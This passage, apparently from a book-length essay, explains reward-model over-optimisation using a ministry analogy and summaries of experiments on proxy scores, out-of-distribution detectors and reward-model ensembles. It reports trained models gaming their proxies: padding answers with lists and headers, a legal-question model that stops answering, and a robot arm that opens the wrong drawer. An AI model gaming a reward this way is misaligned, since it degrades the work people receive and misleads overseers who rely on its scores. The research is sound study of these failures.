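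Real trials are less informative than that. Starting from the estimate of +0.3, a free trial that measured the programme's value with an independent error of 5 would be worth about 2.7 units, and one with an error of 20 about 1.1. A trial that asked the satisfaction question again would be worth nothing if it repeated the proxy's mistake. For the drug, the ministry needs evidence that is unlikely to go wrong in the same way as the score. It could give volunteers the drug for three months, stop it, and ask them some time later whether they miss or regret those months. Craving or poor memory might make their answers wrong too, but being content when asked would no longer guarantee a favourable answer.

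The ministry could also enlarge the checked region in steps, checking the score at each step against a better source. Raising the dose gradually would test more extreme scores, but the doubt about whether drug-induced contentment is worth having applies at every dose. The ministry would learn more from treatments such as talking therapy or antidepressants, which act on mood without changing people's circumstances and which many people have already lived with for years. If long interviews with those people and their families agreed with the score, the drug would be closer to what the ministry had checked.

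It isn't clear which options are reversible when dealing with an unfamiliar mind. A company that is unsure whether its language model has welfare can store the model instead of deleting it, which is inexpensive and keeps the choice open. It can also give the model fewer of the tasks it reliably avoids when given a choice. But any suffering the model has already experienced can't be undone, and if it can't suffer, each restriction makes it less useful to its users for no benefit. A small trial limits the possible harm in both cases, but someone still has to decide what result would count as favorable.

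## Experiments that push a reward model past its training data

With AI systems, researchers can come close to checking what optimising a proxy does to the real target, which nobody could do by giving a country the contentment drug. They choose a gold score to stand in for the target and a proxy that imitates it but takes fewer resources to produce. They optimise the system against the proxy alone and periodically grade its outputs with the gold score. If the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score has started to fall, the researchers can see when over-optimisation set in and whether a remedy would have prevented it.

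### Curves with a peak

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold score came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this model to label about 100,000 pairs of responses, trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels, and optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-$n$ draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning updates the model so that it produces high-scoring responses more often.

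They measured how far the outputs had moved as $d = \sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence from the original model. The gain in the gold score closely fitted two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

For best-of-$n$, $\alpha$ is how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ is how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Since $K$ is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, each distance corresponds to a number of responses. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 responses, is still 0.95 with a thousand, and falls to 0.38 with a million. A developer who checked the gold score only once or twice could easily miss such a slow decline.

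Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peak gold scores. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning didn't measurably raise the gold score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early. The curves are less useful for deciding when to stop, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting gold scores. A developer without gold scores could perhaps use the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted for a similar model.

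### Marking by rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with a newer kind of proxy. To train language models on questions with no single right answer, many developers now write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the upper age limit", and have another language model mark each response against it. The medical rubrics in this study had about 30 criteria each. A cheap judge, GPT-4o mini, marked every response in training. Every 20 training steps, it and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also marked the model's answers to 1,000 medical questions from a separate benchmark whose rubrics were written by physicians. The stronger judge cost at least twenty times as much, which made it too expensive to use for training.

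In the run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the proxy and gold scores both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell more than 21 points from its peak. Late in that run, the model filled its answers with repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer reached the length limit.

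Yang and colleagues suspected that the trouble came from rewarding the same criteria at every step. A model that learns to open with a tidy bulleted summary satisfies "well-organized" on every question, whatever the summary contains. Their remedy removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step. All the responses to one question still face the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. These are the gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

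| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria hardly changed the peak medical score, but it slowed the decline afterwards. With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell 16.4 points by step 600, compared with 21.5 when none were dropped. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good.

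The science improvement is fairly large, but I wouldn't put much weight on the medical one. Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with half the criteria dropped. One run averaged 26.2 in the later steps, and the other averaged 23.1, about the same as the 23.2 without dropout. The two dropout runs differed by 3.1 points, more than the 1.9-point gain in the table.

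Stopping the ordinary medical run at step 240 would have given 31.2, better than the late average of any dropout run, but only the gold score showed that this was the time to stop.

### The gold score is a proxy too

Yang and colleagues point out that the stronger judge being harsher overall would not explain why the gold curve fell while the proxy rose, because a fixed bias would move the whole curve up or down. They acknowledge that a bias that changes with the model's style could explain it. If the stronger judge scores long lists especially low, some of the decline may reflect that bias. Both judges also use the same rubric, so neither's scores will reflect strengths or faults that the rubric leaves out.

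Gao and colleagues' gold score has a similar weakness, because it comes from another reward model built on the same kind of language model as the proxies. If the gold model and a proxy share a mistake, answers that exploit it count as successes, just as the contentment drug would in the ministry's interviews. Some experiments instead use arithmetic problems with known answers, or a simulator that records what a robot did. These measures are closer to the truth, but mainly because the researchers chose tasks where the target is easy to state.

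The experiments also rarely compare the proxy with human intuition. They show that following a proxy too far can do harm, but not that people relying on intuition would have done any better. One could test this by showing people answers from steps 240 and 600 of the medical run, without the rubric, and asking which they would rather receive. If they reliably preferred the earlier answers, their intuition would have picked up something the cheap judge missed. If they rated the tidy lists as highly as the cheap judge did, asking them would have added nothing.

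### Penalising unfamiliar answers

If a proxy goes wrong mostly on unusual outputs, it may help to mark those down. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, did this for best-of-$n$. They took the internal features that a reward model computes when it reads a response, and trained a small second network to predict those features on ordinary responses. The second network should predict well on responses like the ones it has seen and badly on strange ones, so they used its error as a measure of strangeness. With $\hat r$ for the proxy score and $a$ for the prediction error, they choose the response with the highest

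$$\hat r - \lambda a,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise strangeness.

They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model called OASST on three sets of reasoning problems, where the gold score was whether the final answer was correct. The predictor had seen only responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Each entry gives the best accuracy at any number of responses, followed by the accuracy with 512:

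| Problems | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on arithmetic. More surprisingly, ignoring the proxy and picking the most typical-looking response (last column) worked better than using the proxy, with or without the penalty, on both kinds of problem that the predictor hadn't seen. Much of the gain therefore came from abandoning the proxy, which is consistent with reliability weighting for a source this poor, rather than from using it more carefully.

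Picking the typical response works when the model's typical answers are often right. It can't find an excellent answer that looks unusual.

The method needs prompts and ordinary responses to train the predictor, but no correct answers. Choosing $\lambda$ is harder. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, Yu and colleagues mixed the two scores, varying the penalty's weight from 0 (proxy alone) to 1 (penalty alone). With 512 responses, a weight of 0.2 gave 72.5% accuracy, barely above the proxy's 71.2%, while 0.8 gave 81.0%. Picking the weight from such a comparison means using the gold score.

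### Stopping before the peak

The highest of many scores usually includes a favourable error, a problem economists call the winner's curse. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) address this with HedgeTune, an algorithm that chooses how many responses to draw so that selection stops where the true reward peaks. It applies to best-of-$n$ and to two variants, one that favours high scores without always taking the highest and one that draws a random number of responses.

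An invented example shows what the algorithm has to find. Rank all possible responses by proxy score and let $u$ be a response's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Suppose that its target value is $u - u^{50}$. For the bottom nine-tenths of responses, the target follows the proxy almost exactly. In the top few per cent it collapses, as it might if the very highest scores went to responses that exploit the proxy. The best of $n$ responses then has an expected target value of

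$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+50}.$$

| Responses drawn | 1 | 7 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected target | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

The right number is seven. Nothing in the proxy scores would reveal this, since they keep improving all the way to 500.

In best-of-$n$ sampling, if the target changes direction at most once as the proxy rises, then the expected target also changes direction at most once as $n$ grows, which would make the best $n$ easy to find. Khalaf and colleagues state this result, for selection strength in general, for any target that is bounded and never negative, which is too broad. A counterexample is the target $u - u^{50} + u^{5000}$, where $u$ is a response's rank by proxy score, scaled from 0 to 1, and a tiny group at the very top is excellent. The expected target peaks at seven responses, falls to about 0.18 at 500 and climbs back to 0.51 at 5,000.

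They report that HedgeTune finds the peak for all three selection methods, and that choosing the setting this way clearly beats ordinary best-of-$n$ with little extra computation. The algorithm needs both proxy and true scores as input. Best-of-$n$ only returns responses that the model could already have produced, so true scores for a large enough sample of ordinary responses are sufficient to work out the whole curve. The sample has to be large because the best of 100 responses usually comes from the top few per cent. HedgeTune is a sensible way to use the evidence if a developer can collect that many true scores, but a ministry with no true scores for any contentment drug cannot use it.

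### Keeping to what the reward model has read

A KL penalty limits how far a model moves from where it started, but the starting model and the reward model's training data may cover different ground. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, try to fence off the right region directly. Their method, BSPO, works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time:

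1. Train the reward model to do a second job, which is to predict the next token in the responses it learned from.
2. While the language model is training, look up how probable each token it writes would have been in those responses.
3. If the probability is below one in 10,000, treat the token as unsupported and replace the estimate of the reward to come with a very low number.
4. Otherwise, leave the estimate alone and train as usual.

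To test whether the boundary between supported and unsupported tokens was in the right place, Dai and colleagues measured how often the proxy and the gold model agreed about which of two responses was better. In three repetitions, they agreed on 72% to 76% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58% to 62% when they didn't. Guessing would give 50%. So the proxy is much worse outside the supported region, though still better than guessing, and inside it the proxy still gets about a quarter of the pairs wrong.

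The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold model and three smaller proxies to train Alpaca-7B, an early chat model. With ordinary reinforcement learning, unsupported tokens became more common and the gold score eventually fell. With BSPO, those tokens stayed rare, and the gold score kept rising at KL distances where a KL penalty had already failed. In a separate test, GPT-4o compared responses in place of human judges. The model trained with BSPO beat the original model 61.5% of the time, while the one trained without a penalty was slightly worse than the original, winning 46.8%.

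This is the most promising of the three remedies for someone without gold scores, because it draws the boundary from the reward model's own training data. Developers who use someone else's reward model often don't have that data. Dai and colleagues add that the reward model may be unable to judge any response to an unfamiliar prompt, a problem the method doesn't address. A response can also be new as a whole even though each of its tokens is ordinary in context.

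BSPO provably improves at every step until it reaches the best supported policy, but "best" here means scored highest by the reward model. The proof doesn't establish that those scores are accurate, even within the supported region.

### When the distance looks small

If outputs barely move from the reference distribution, one might expect the gold score to be safe. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, describe a case where it seems not to have been. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately bad proxy, which rewarded citations, legal jargon and length and ignored whether the answer was correct. These are three early checkpoints out of 476 training steps, with accuracy measured on 84 questions:

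| Step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.35 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.34 | 0.44 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.09 | 0.33 |

Accuracy fell by 17 percentage points between steps 15 and 45, which is more than the reported divergences should allow. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of $K$ can change the probability of any event by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. That limits the change from the original model to 2 points at step 15 and 6 at step 45, so the two checkpoints should differ by at most about 8 points. Chance could account for some of the discrepancy, since the whole drop amounts to 14 questions in a single training run.

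The divergence is more likely an average per token, which is how common software for this kind of training reports it. A 150-token response would then have a total divergence of about 1.1, large enough to allow almost any change in accuracy. If so, the result is consistent with the mathematics of divergence limits, and it shows that a developer who sees 0.007 in a log can wrongly conclude that the model has hardly changed.

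By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped from 0.50 to 0.07, mainly because the model had mostly stopped giving answers. The share of its responses that ended with a proper "yes" or "no" fell from 90% before training to 11% afterwards.

Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to exploit abstention or its answers were cut off. They prove that never answering is an optimal response to this proxy under certain assumptions. A bare correct "yes" scored about −1.1, while the long responses late in training averaged about 1.0. But Sahoo and Shenk also limited responses to 256 tokens and asked for the answer at the end. The proxy rewarded length beyond that limit, so responses grew until they hit it, which may have cut off the answer. Either way, the proxy didn't penalize failing to answer, which amounts to setting the penalty for abstaining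 in Chow's rule to zero.

They also think a lay reader would find the long, citation-filled responses authoritative. This conjecture is plausible, and if it is true, intuition would be wrong in the same cases as the proxy.

### When success and failure rise together

The gold score can also rise throughout training and still hide a problem. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The proxy was Robometer, a reward model that judges from camera images whether a robot has done what it was told. The simulator recorded which drawer actually moved. For comparison, they trained the same robot on the simulator's own record of whether it had completed the task:

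| | Task success | Opened the wrong drawer and failed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Change after training on Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Change after training on task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The overall figure was high because most failures were clumsy attempts that got nowhere, which are easy to recognise. Someone who checked that figure beforehand might have been reassured, and the success rate would also have pleased them.

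Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If $p_0(\tau)$ is how often the untrained robot produces some sequence of movements $\tau$, $r(\tau)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the best policy produces it with probability proportional to

$$p_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

With a strong penalty, a type of outcome becomes more common whenever its average reward is higher than the average for the outcomes it competes with. Before training, successes averaged 0.64 on Robometer, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Successes and wrong-drawer failures should therefore both become more common, and clumsy failures less common.

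In a rough calculation where every attempt receives the average reward for its kind and $\beta$ is 0.5, the formula predicts 30% successes and 23% wrong-drawer failures, close to the measured rates of about 27% and 25% after training. I chose $\beta$ to fit those rates, so this illustrates the formula rather than testing it. The KL divergence between the old and new mix of outcomes is about 0.1, so even a tight limit on how far the mix can shift would still allow the problem.

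Luo and colleagues found that optimising more gently only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures. Robots trained on rewards without the flaw behind these failures ended up about as far from the starting policy, so distance couldn't distinguish good training from bad. A penalty on unfamiliar behaviour would probably not have helped either, because the proxy was wrong about behaviour that was common in the reference distribution. The robot already opened the wrong drawer about one time in seven before training.

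The explanation also yields a check that can be run before training. The untrained robot makes a few hundred attempts, which are sorted by outcome to see whether any kind of failure scores above competing outcomes. Luo and colleagues ran this check in nine studies, seven of them before training, and it was right each time. In a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube with a decoy nearby, and the check flagged one of three arrangements. Training on Robometer raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and reduced it to zero in the other two.

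The reward was repaired by putting every object the instruction hadn't mentioned back in its place in the simulator, rendering the images again and scoring those with Robometer. A robot then got no credit for opening the wrong drawer. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9, about the same as with training on task completion. The repair also helped on a physical robot arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials after training on Robometer and 11% after training on the repaired reward.

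The check needs only 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 in one training run. But someone first has to think of opening the wrong drawer as a separate kind of failure. The ministry could run the same check on its forty programmes by testing whether any kind of harm tends to come with a high satisfaction score, but it would find only the kinds of harm it had thought to record.

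## Whether out-of-distribution detectors find the edge of reliability

The robot arm's reward model misjudged a familiar kind of failure, in which the arm opened the wrong drawer. Out-of-distribution detectors test whether a case is unlike those already checked, but people who rely on a proxy need to know whether the proxy is wrong about that case.

### Novelty and error

The ministry's satisfaction score can be right or wrong about familiar and unfamiliar programmes alike:

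| | The score is right | The score is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Like the checked programmes | A new rent subsidy raises the score, and tenants live better | A job course raises the score only because the second survey followed a holiday |
| Unlike them | The ministry's first debt write-off raises the score, and debtors live better | The full dose of the contentment drug raises the score by 2.8 points, and contentment turns out not to be enough |

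The weak dose of the drug may belong with the job course. A detector computes a number $s(x)$ from the ministry's record $x$ of a case. If the records for a rent subsidy and the weak dose are identical, $s(x)$ is the same for both, even with a better method or more data.

The ministry could record more, such as what caused the rise. But each extra characteristic makes more cases look new. Sorting programmes into ten bands on each of three characteristics gives 1,000 combinations, and forty programmes cover at most forty of them. A detector that flagged every empty combination would probably flag many harmless programmes along with the drug.

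Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that novelty is itself a proxy for what engineers want to detect, which is a model's errors. They illustrate this with a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the original pictures and fell as brightness increased. Yet it still recognised a cat in a picture at the highest brightness, and it misclassified an unaltered picture of a frog.

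Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of original and brightened pictures, and has a perfect novelty detector that flags every brightened picture and nothing else. The network's accuracies imply these results:

| Brightness level | Accuracy on brightened pictures | Share of flagged pictures that are errors | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 20% | 76% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 45% | 88% |
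| 4 | 37.9% | 62% | 91% |

At the mildest level, the perfect detector would reject about four correct answers for every error it caught and still miss a quarter of the errors.

It is also unclear when a picture becomes out-of-distribution. Guérin and colleagues cite work showing that, for data as complex as images, even ordinary test pictures almost never lie between the training pictures, so only the training pictures are clearly familiar. Guérin and colleagues would rather grade detectors by the model errors they catch. That is easy with labelled pictures, but the ministry has something close to right answers for only forty programmes. They also found that detectors work better when engineers leave out the training cases the model got wrong. The ministry should therefore define "familiar" by the thirty-five programmes where the interviews confirmed the score, not by all forty.

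*Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* (2024) instead trains a second model to predict an image model's errors on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The ministry can't do this for contentment drugs because it has no known errors to train on.

### What the detectors measure

Most detectors use one of four signals:

- A classifier usually assigns a probability to each possible label. Confidence-based detectors flag a case if the highest of these probabilities is low.
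- A neural network turns each input into a list of internal numbers, called features, before it picks a label. Feature-based detectors flag a case whose features are far from those of the training cases.
- A density model estimates how probable each input is under the familiar distribution, and the detector flags improbable ones.
- An ensemble is a set of models that engineers train separately for the same task. The detector flags a case on which they disagree.

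A common feature-based method, the Mahalanobis distance, takes the features $e(x)$ and finds the nearest class average $\mu_c$, after adjusting for how much the features normally vary and move together (the covariance matrix $\Sigma$):

$$d(x) = \min_c\,(e(x) - \mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x) - \mu_c).$$

The penalty on strange responses in best-of-$n$ sampling also used a reward model's features, though it measured how hard they were to predict.

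Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that none of these signals measures whether a case comes from a different distribution. Training rewards a network only for learning features that help it tell the familiar classes apart, and those features may not separate familiar cases from novel ones. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance was higher for a dog than for a familiar picture only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

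Even when the network has learned useful features, it is hard to know which to use. Li and colleagues improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most informative directions in the features. But they needed the novel pictures to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for one set of novel pictures made detection worse on others.

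When confidence-based detectors were set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, they also accepted more than 60% of novel ones, on average across 14 image models. They did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures, because the models' confidence was as high for stripes as for familiar objects.

Density seems closest to what one wants to measure, but a case can be improbable without being novel. Suppose familiar and novel cases both follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for familiar cases and mean 2 for novel ones. Cases at −2 and +2 are then equally improbable among familiar cases. But a case at +2 is about seven times as likely among novel cases as among familiar ones, while a case at −2 is about 400 times less likely. A density detector has to treat the two cases alike unless someone knows where the novel cases will be.

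The members of an ensemble disagree when the training data leave several answers open, so adding familiar data makes them agree more, even about novel cases. Li and colleagues found that a related method, which uses one model with a range of plausible settings, became worse at detecting novelty when given more training data.

Training a detector on out-of-distribution examples helps only if they resemble what it meets later. Li and colleagues taught a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then correctly classed bottles and cans as "anything else", but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A ministry that trained a detector on alcohol and sleeping pills might catch the contentment drug but miss a flattering phone app.

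### Scoring both at once

Some of these failures matter less if the aim is to catch errors. Li and colleagues criticise confidence-based detectors for flagging familiar pictures that contain several objects, but a classifier may well mislabel such pictures, so flagging them helps avoid mistakes. They also report that a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was nearly as confident on sentence pairs from a different collection, SNLI, as on familiar ones, so detectors missed over 95% of the SNLI pairs. But SNLI poses the same kind of question with the same three possible answers, so the model may have judged many of those pairs correctly.

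A system can also measure novelty and confidence separately, and accept an answer only if novelty is low enough and confidence is high enough. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested this with F1, a score that combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of familiar cases that the system accepts and gets right. On a task with a hundred kinds of picture, confidence alone scored 67.4 when the novel pictures were similar to the familiar ones and 57.0 when they were clearly different. Adding the best novelty measure for each raised these scores to 67.7 and 59.2. Adding a second measure couldn't have lowered F1, because the figures use the best thresholds for the test pictures, and the novelty threshold can always be set so that every picture passes.

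In practice, people have to choose thresholds before they know what kind of novel input they will face. In a more realistic test, the same researchers chose thresholds using one set of novel pictures and then tried them on handwritten digits. The two measures together scored 26.0 and confidence alone scored 24.4, but the right thresholds for digits would have given 31.9 and 27.2. For confidence alone, the right thresholds would have raised the score more than adding the second measure did.

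Their scoring counts every accepted novel picture as a mistake. That is fair when the classifier has no label for what the picture shows, but it leaves out cases like the debt write-off, which are unfamiliar but which the proxy still scores correctly.

### What familiar cases can teach

More data may not solve these problems. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied algorithms that learn from familiar cases alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar cases, gets as close as one likes to the best available detector, whichever of the permitted kinds of novelty turns up. They prove that no algorithm can do this if every combination of familiar and novel cases is permitted.

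The main obstacle is that ordinary and novel programmes can look the same to a detector. Suppose that a quarter of ordinary programmes and half of novel ones raise the score by between 0.3 and 0.5 points, and that the detector's only input is this rise. If 1% of programmes are novel, the detector should accept everything in that range, because nearly all the programmes there are ordinary. If 90% are novel, it should flag everything there. The best detector therefore depends on how common novel programmes are, which can't be estimated from ordinary programmes alone, however many there are.

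Even without overlap, detection is often unlearnable. Fang and colleagues show that standard fully connected neural networks can learn detection in general only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They get better results in narrower settings, such as when every novel case is at least some fixed distance from every familiar one. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere.

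Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition so that the amount of data needed can depend on the situation. Even then, a detector can be learned only if familiar and novel cases are separated by a gap of known size, because a lack of overlap is not enough. Their algorithm accepts a case only if it lies within that distance of one already seen. It never accepts a novel case, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the data accumulate. This rule is sensible for the ministry if it knows the size of the gap. But there is no gap between the weak dose and an ordinary programme unless the ministry records what caused the rise. The theorem also doesn't show that the score is right about the programmes the algorithm accepts.

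### When most alarms are false

A detector that performs well on a benchmark can still be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose local offices send the ministry 10,000 programmes, of which 1% are novel. The detector catches 95% of the novel ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 95 | 5 |
| Ordinary | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are for novel programmes. If the ministry abstains on every alarm, it will hold up 495 ordinary programmes.

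Abstaining on the flagged programmes also won't avoid many mistakes. Suppose the score gets the direction wrong for one in eight ordinary programmes, as in the original forty, and for half of the novel ones, and that ordinary programmes that set off an alarm are no more error-prone than the others. The score is then wrong about 18.5% of the flagged programmes and 12.5% of the unflagged ones. The flagged programmes account for only about 109 of roughly 1,290 mistakes. If all mistakes are equally bad, then under Chow's rule the ministry should abstain on the alarms alone only when abstaining is between 12.5% and 18.5% as bad as a mistake. Below that range it should abstain on every programme, and above it on none.

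The case for abstaining is much stronger if mistakes about novel programmes are worse than ordinary ones. If they are twenty times as bad, the expected loss is equivalent to about 1.7 ordinary mistakes per flagged programme and 0.13 per unflagged one. Even then, the ministry should look at the flagged programmes before it delays them, since an official can usually see at a glance whether a programme is for a drug or a bus route. The ministry could also run a second detector. If that detector is equally good and its errors are independent of the first's, 78% of the programmes that both flag will be novel, but the figure stays at 16% if it makes the same errors.

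The share of novel cases can also change once people use the proxy to make decisions. If local offices learn that high scores win funding and invent new ways to raise them, 20% of programmes might be novel, and 83% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Something similar happens when developers train a language model against a reward model and the language model's outputs drift away from the reward model's training data.

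### When reward models disagree

Developers can train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign that an output is unfamiliar. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how well this works in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). For each task and model size, they took five language models that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining, the initial training on general text. They trained each into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models.

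On familiar data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones picked the summary that people preferred 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time. Disagreement also grew as the researchers trained a language model against one of the reward models, so it carries some information about how far the outputs have moved.

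Combining the models also helped. Summaries chosen by the average score of five of the largest reward models, each with different pretraining, beat the original language model's summaries 90% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for five models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate judge not trained on those data also favoured ensembles, but its scores showed more over-optimisation.

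Ensembles of reward models didn't prevent failures that every member scored highly. In models trained to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became short and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that members of an ensemble tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad, but may all extend the same mistaken pattern to cases far from their training data. The list-writing model had moved far from that data, where a detector based on disagreement would have given little warning.

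This is a reason to be cautious about ensembles of closely related models. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), for instance, uses disagreement among three reward models to flag unfamiliar inputs, but all three start from the same 1.7-billion-parameter model and differ in how the researchers resampled the training data. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had earlier found that this kind of uncertainty in language reward models was only weakly related to error, and they suspected that shared pretraining was the cause.

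Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can and cannot reveal. Suppose each of $J$ judges makes an error $c + u_j$ on a response, where $c$ is common to all of them and the $u_j$ are independent with equal variance. Let $D$ be the average squared gap between the judges' scores and their mean. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad E[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

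The common error $c$ doesn't appear in the expected disagreement, and adding judges doesn't reduce it. If $c$ and $u$ each have a variance of 0.5, the error variance is 1 with one judge, 0.6 with five, and never below 0.5. Afrin and Shihab also show that, unless errors are heavy-tailed, the quality of the best of $K$ responses is overstated on average by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, where $v$ is the error variance in the normal case. With 512 responses, that limit is 3.5 for one judge, 2.7 for five and 2.5 for infinitely many.

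No analysis of the judges' scores can reveal the error they all share. If answers written as lists were better than anyone thought, and every judge overrated them by that much less, the scores would be the same. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether lists are better or every judge overrates them. Likewise, satisfaction questionnaires can't settle the dispute between mental-state theorists and their critics over the contentment drug, however many the ministry hands out.

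The ministry needs evidence from outside the ensemble, but one stronger judge may not be enough. Afrin and Shihab prove that random errors in that judge's ratings cannot be distinguished from an error shared by all the others. Two outside judges solve this problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to those of the ensemble. This is most plausible when the two work in different ways, such as an exact checker for mathematical answers and a separate language model. For the drug, what volunteers say some time after stopping it might serve as one outside judge, but it is hard to think of a second.

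## Records of people overriding a formula, or declining to

An official who reads the file on a new programme could independently check the satisfaction score, because she knows things that no questionnaire records. She overrides the score if she decides against its recommendation. Psychologists have compared people's predictions with formulas' predictions for about a century, and economists have more recently measured what happens when people override formulas at work.

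### The professor with a broken leg

In 1957 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked, in the title of an article, when we should use our heads instead of the formula. His best-known example comes from his 1954 book, and Recht (2025) retells it in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. A table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table and expect him to stay at home.

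Few facts justify overriding a formula as strongly as a broken leg does. Overriding a yes-or-no prediction helps only if the formula is wrong more often than right in the cases that people override. The table is right about Glotz nine Fridays in ten, so a fact justifies an override only if it is more than nine times as common on the Fridays when he stays at home as on the Fridays when he goes out. If he looks tired twice as often on the Fridays when he stays at home, there is still an 82% chance that he will go to the cinema on a Friday when he looks tired.

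The broken leg passes this test because it has four properties:

- It is rare. If Glotz broke a leg every month, the 90% would already reflect it.
- It is plain, so two observers will agree about whether the leg is broken.
- It is decisive, because it takes the chance of a cinema trip from 90% to nearly zero.
- It is absent from the data behind the prediction. If the table had a column for injuries, an observer who adjusted for the leg would be counting it twice.

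If ninety of a hundred professors with the same habits go to the cinema, two of the ten who stay at home might have broken legs. An observer who overrides the table for those two gets 92 predictions right instead of 90. If she also overrides it for ten others, on hunches no better than chance, she will be wrong on about nine of them and her total will fall to about 84.

Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes notice things that a formula misses. But he wanted someone to count how often clinicians are right when they say that a patient is different.

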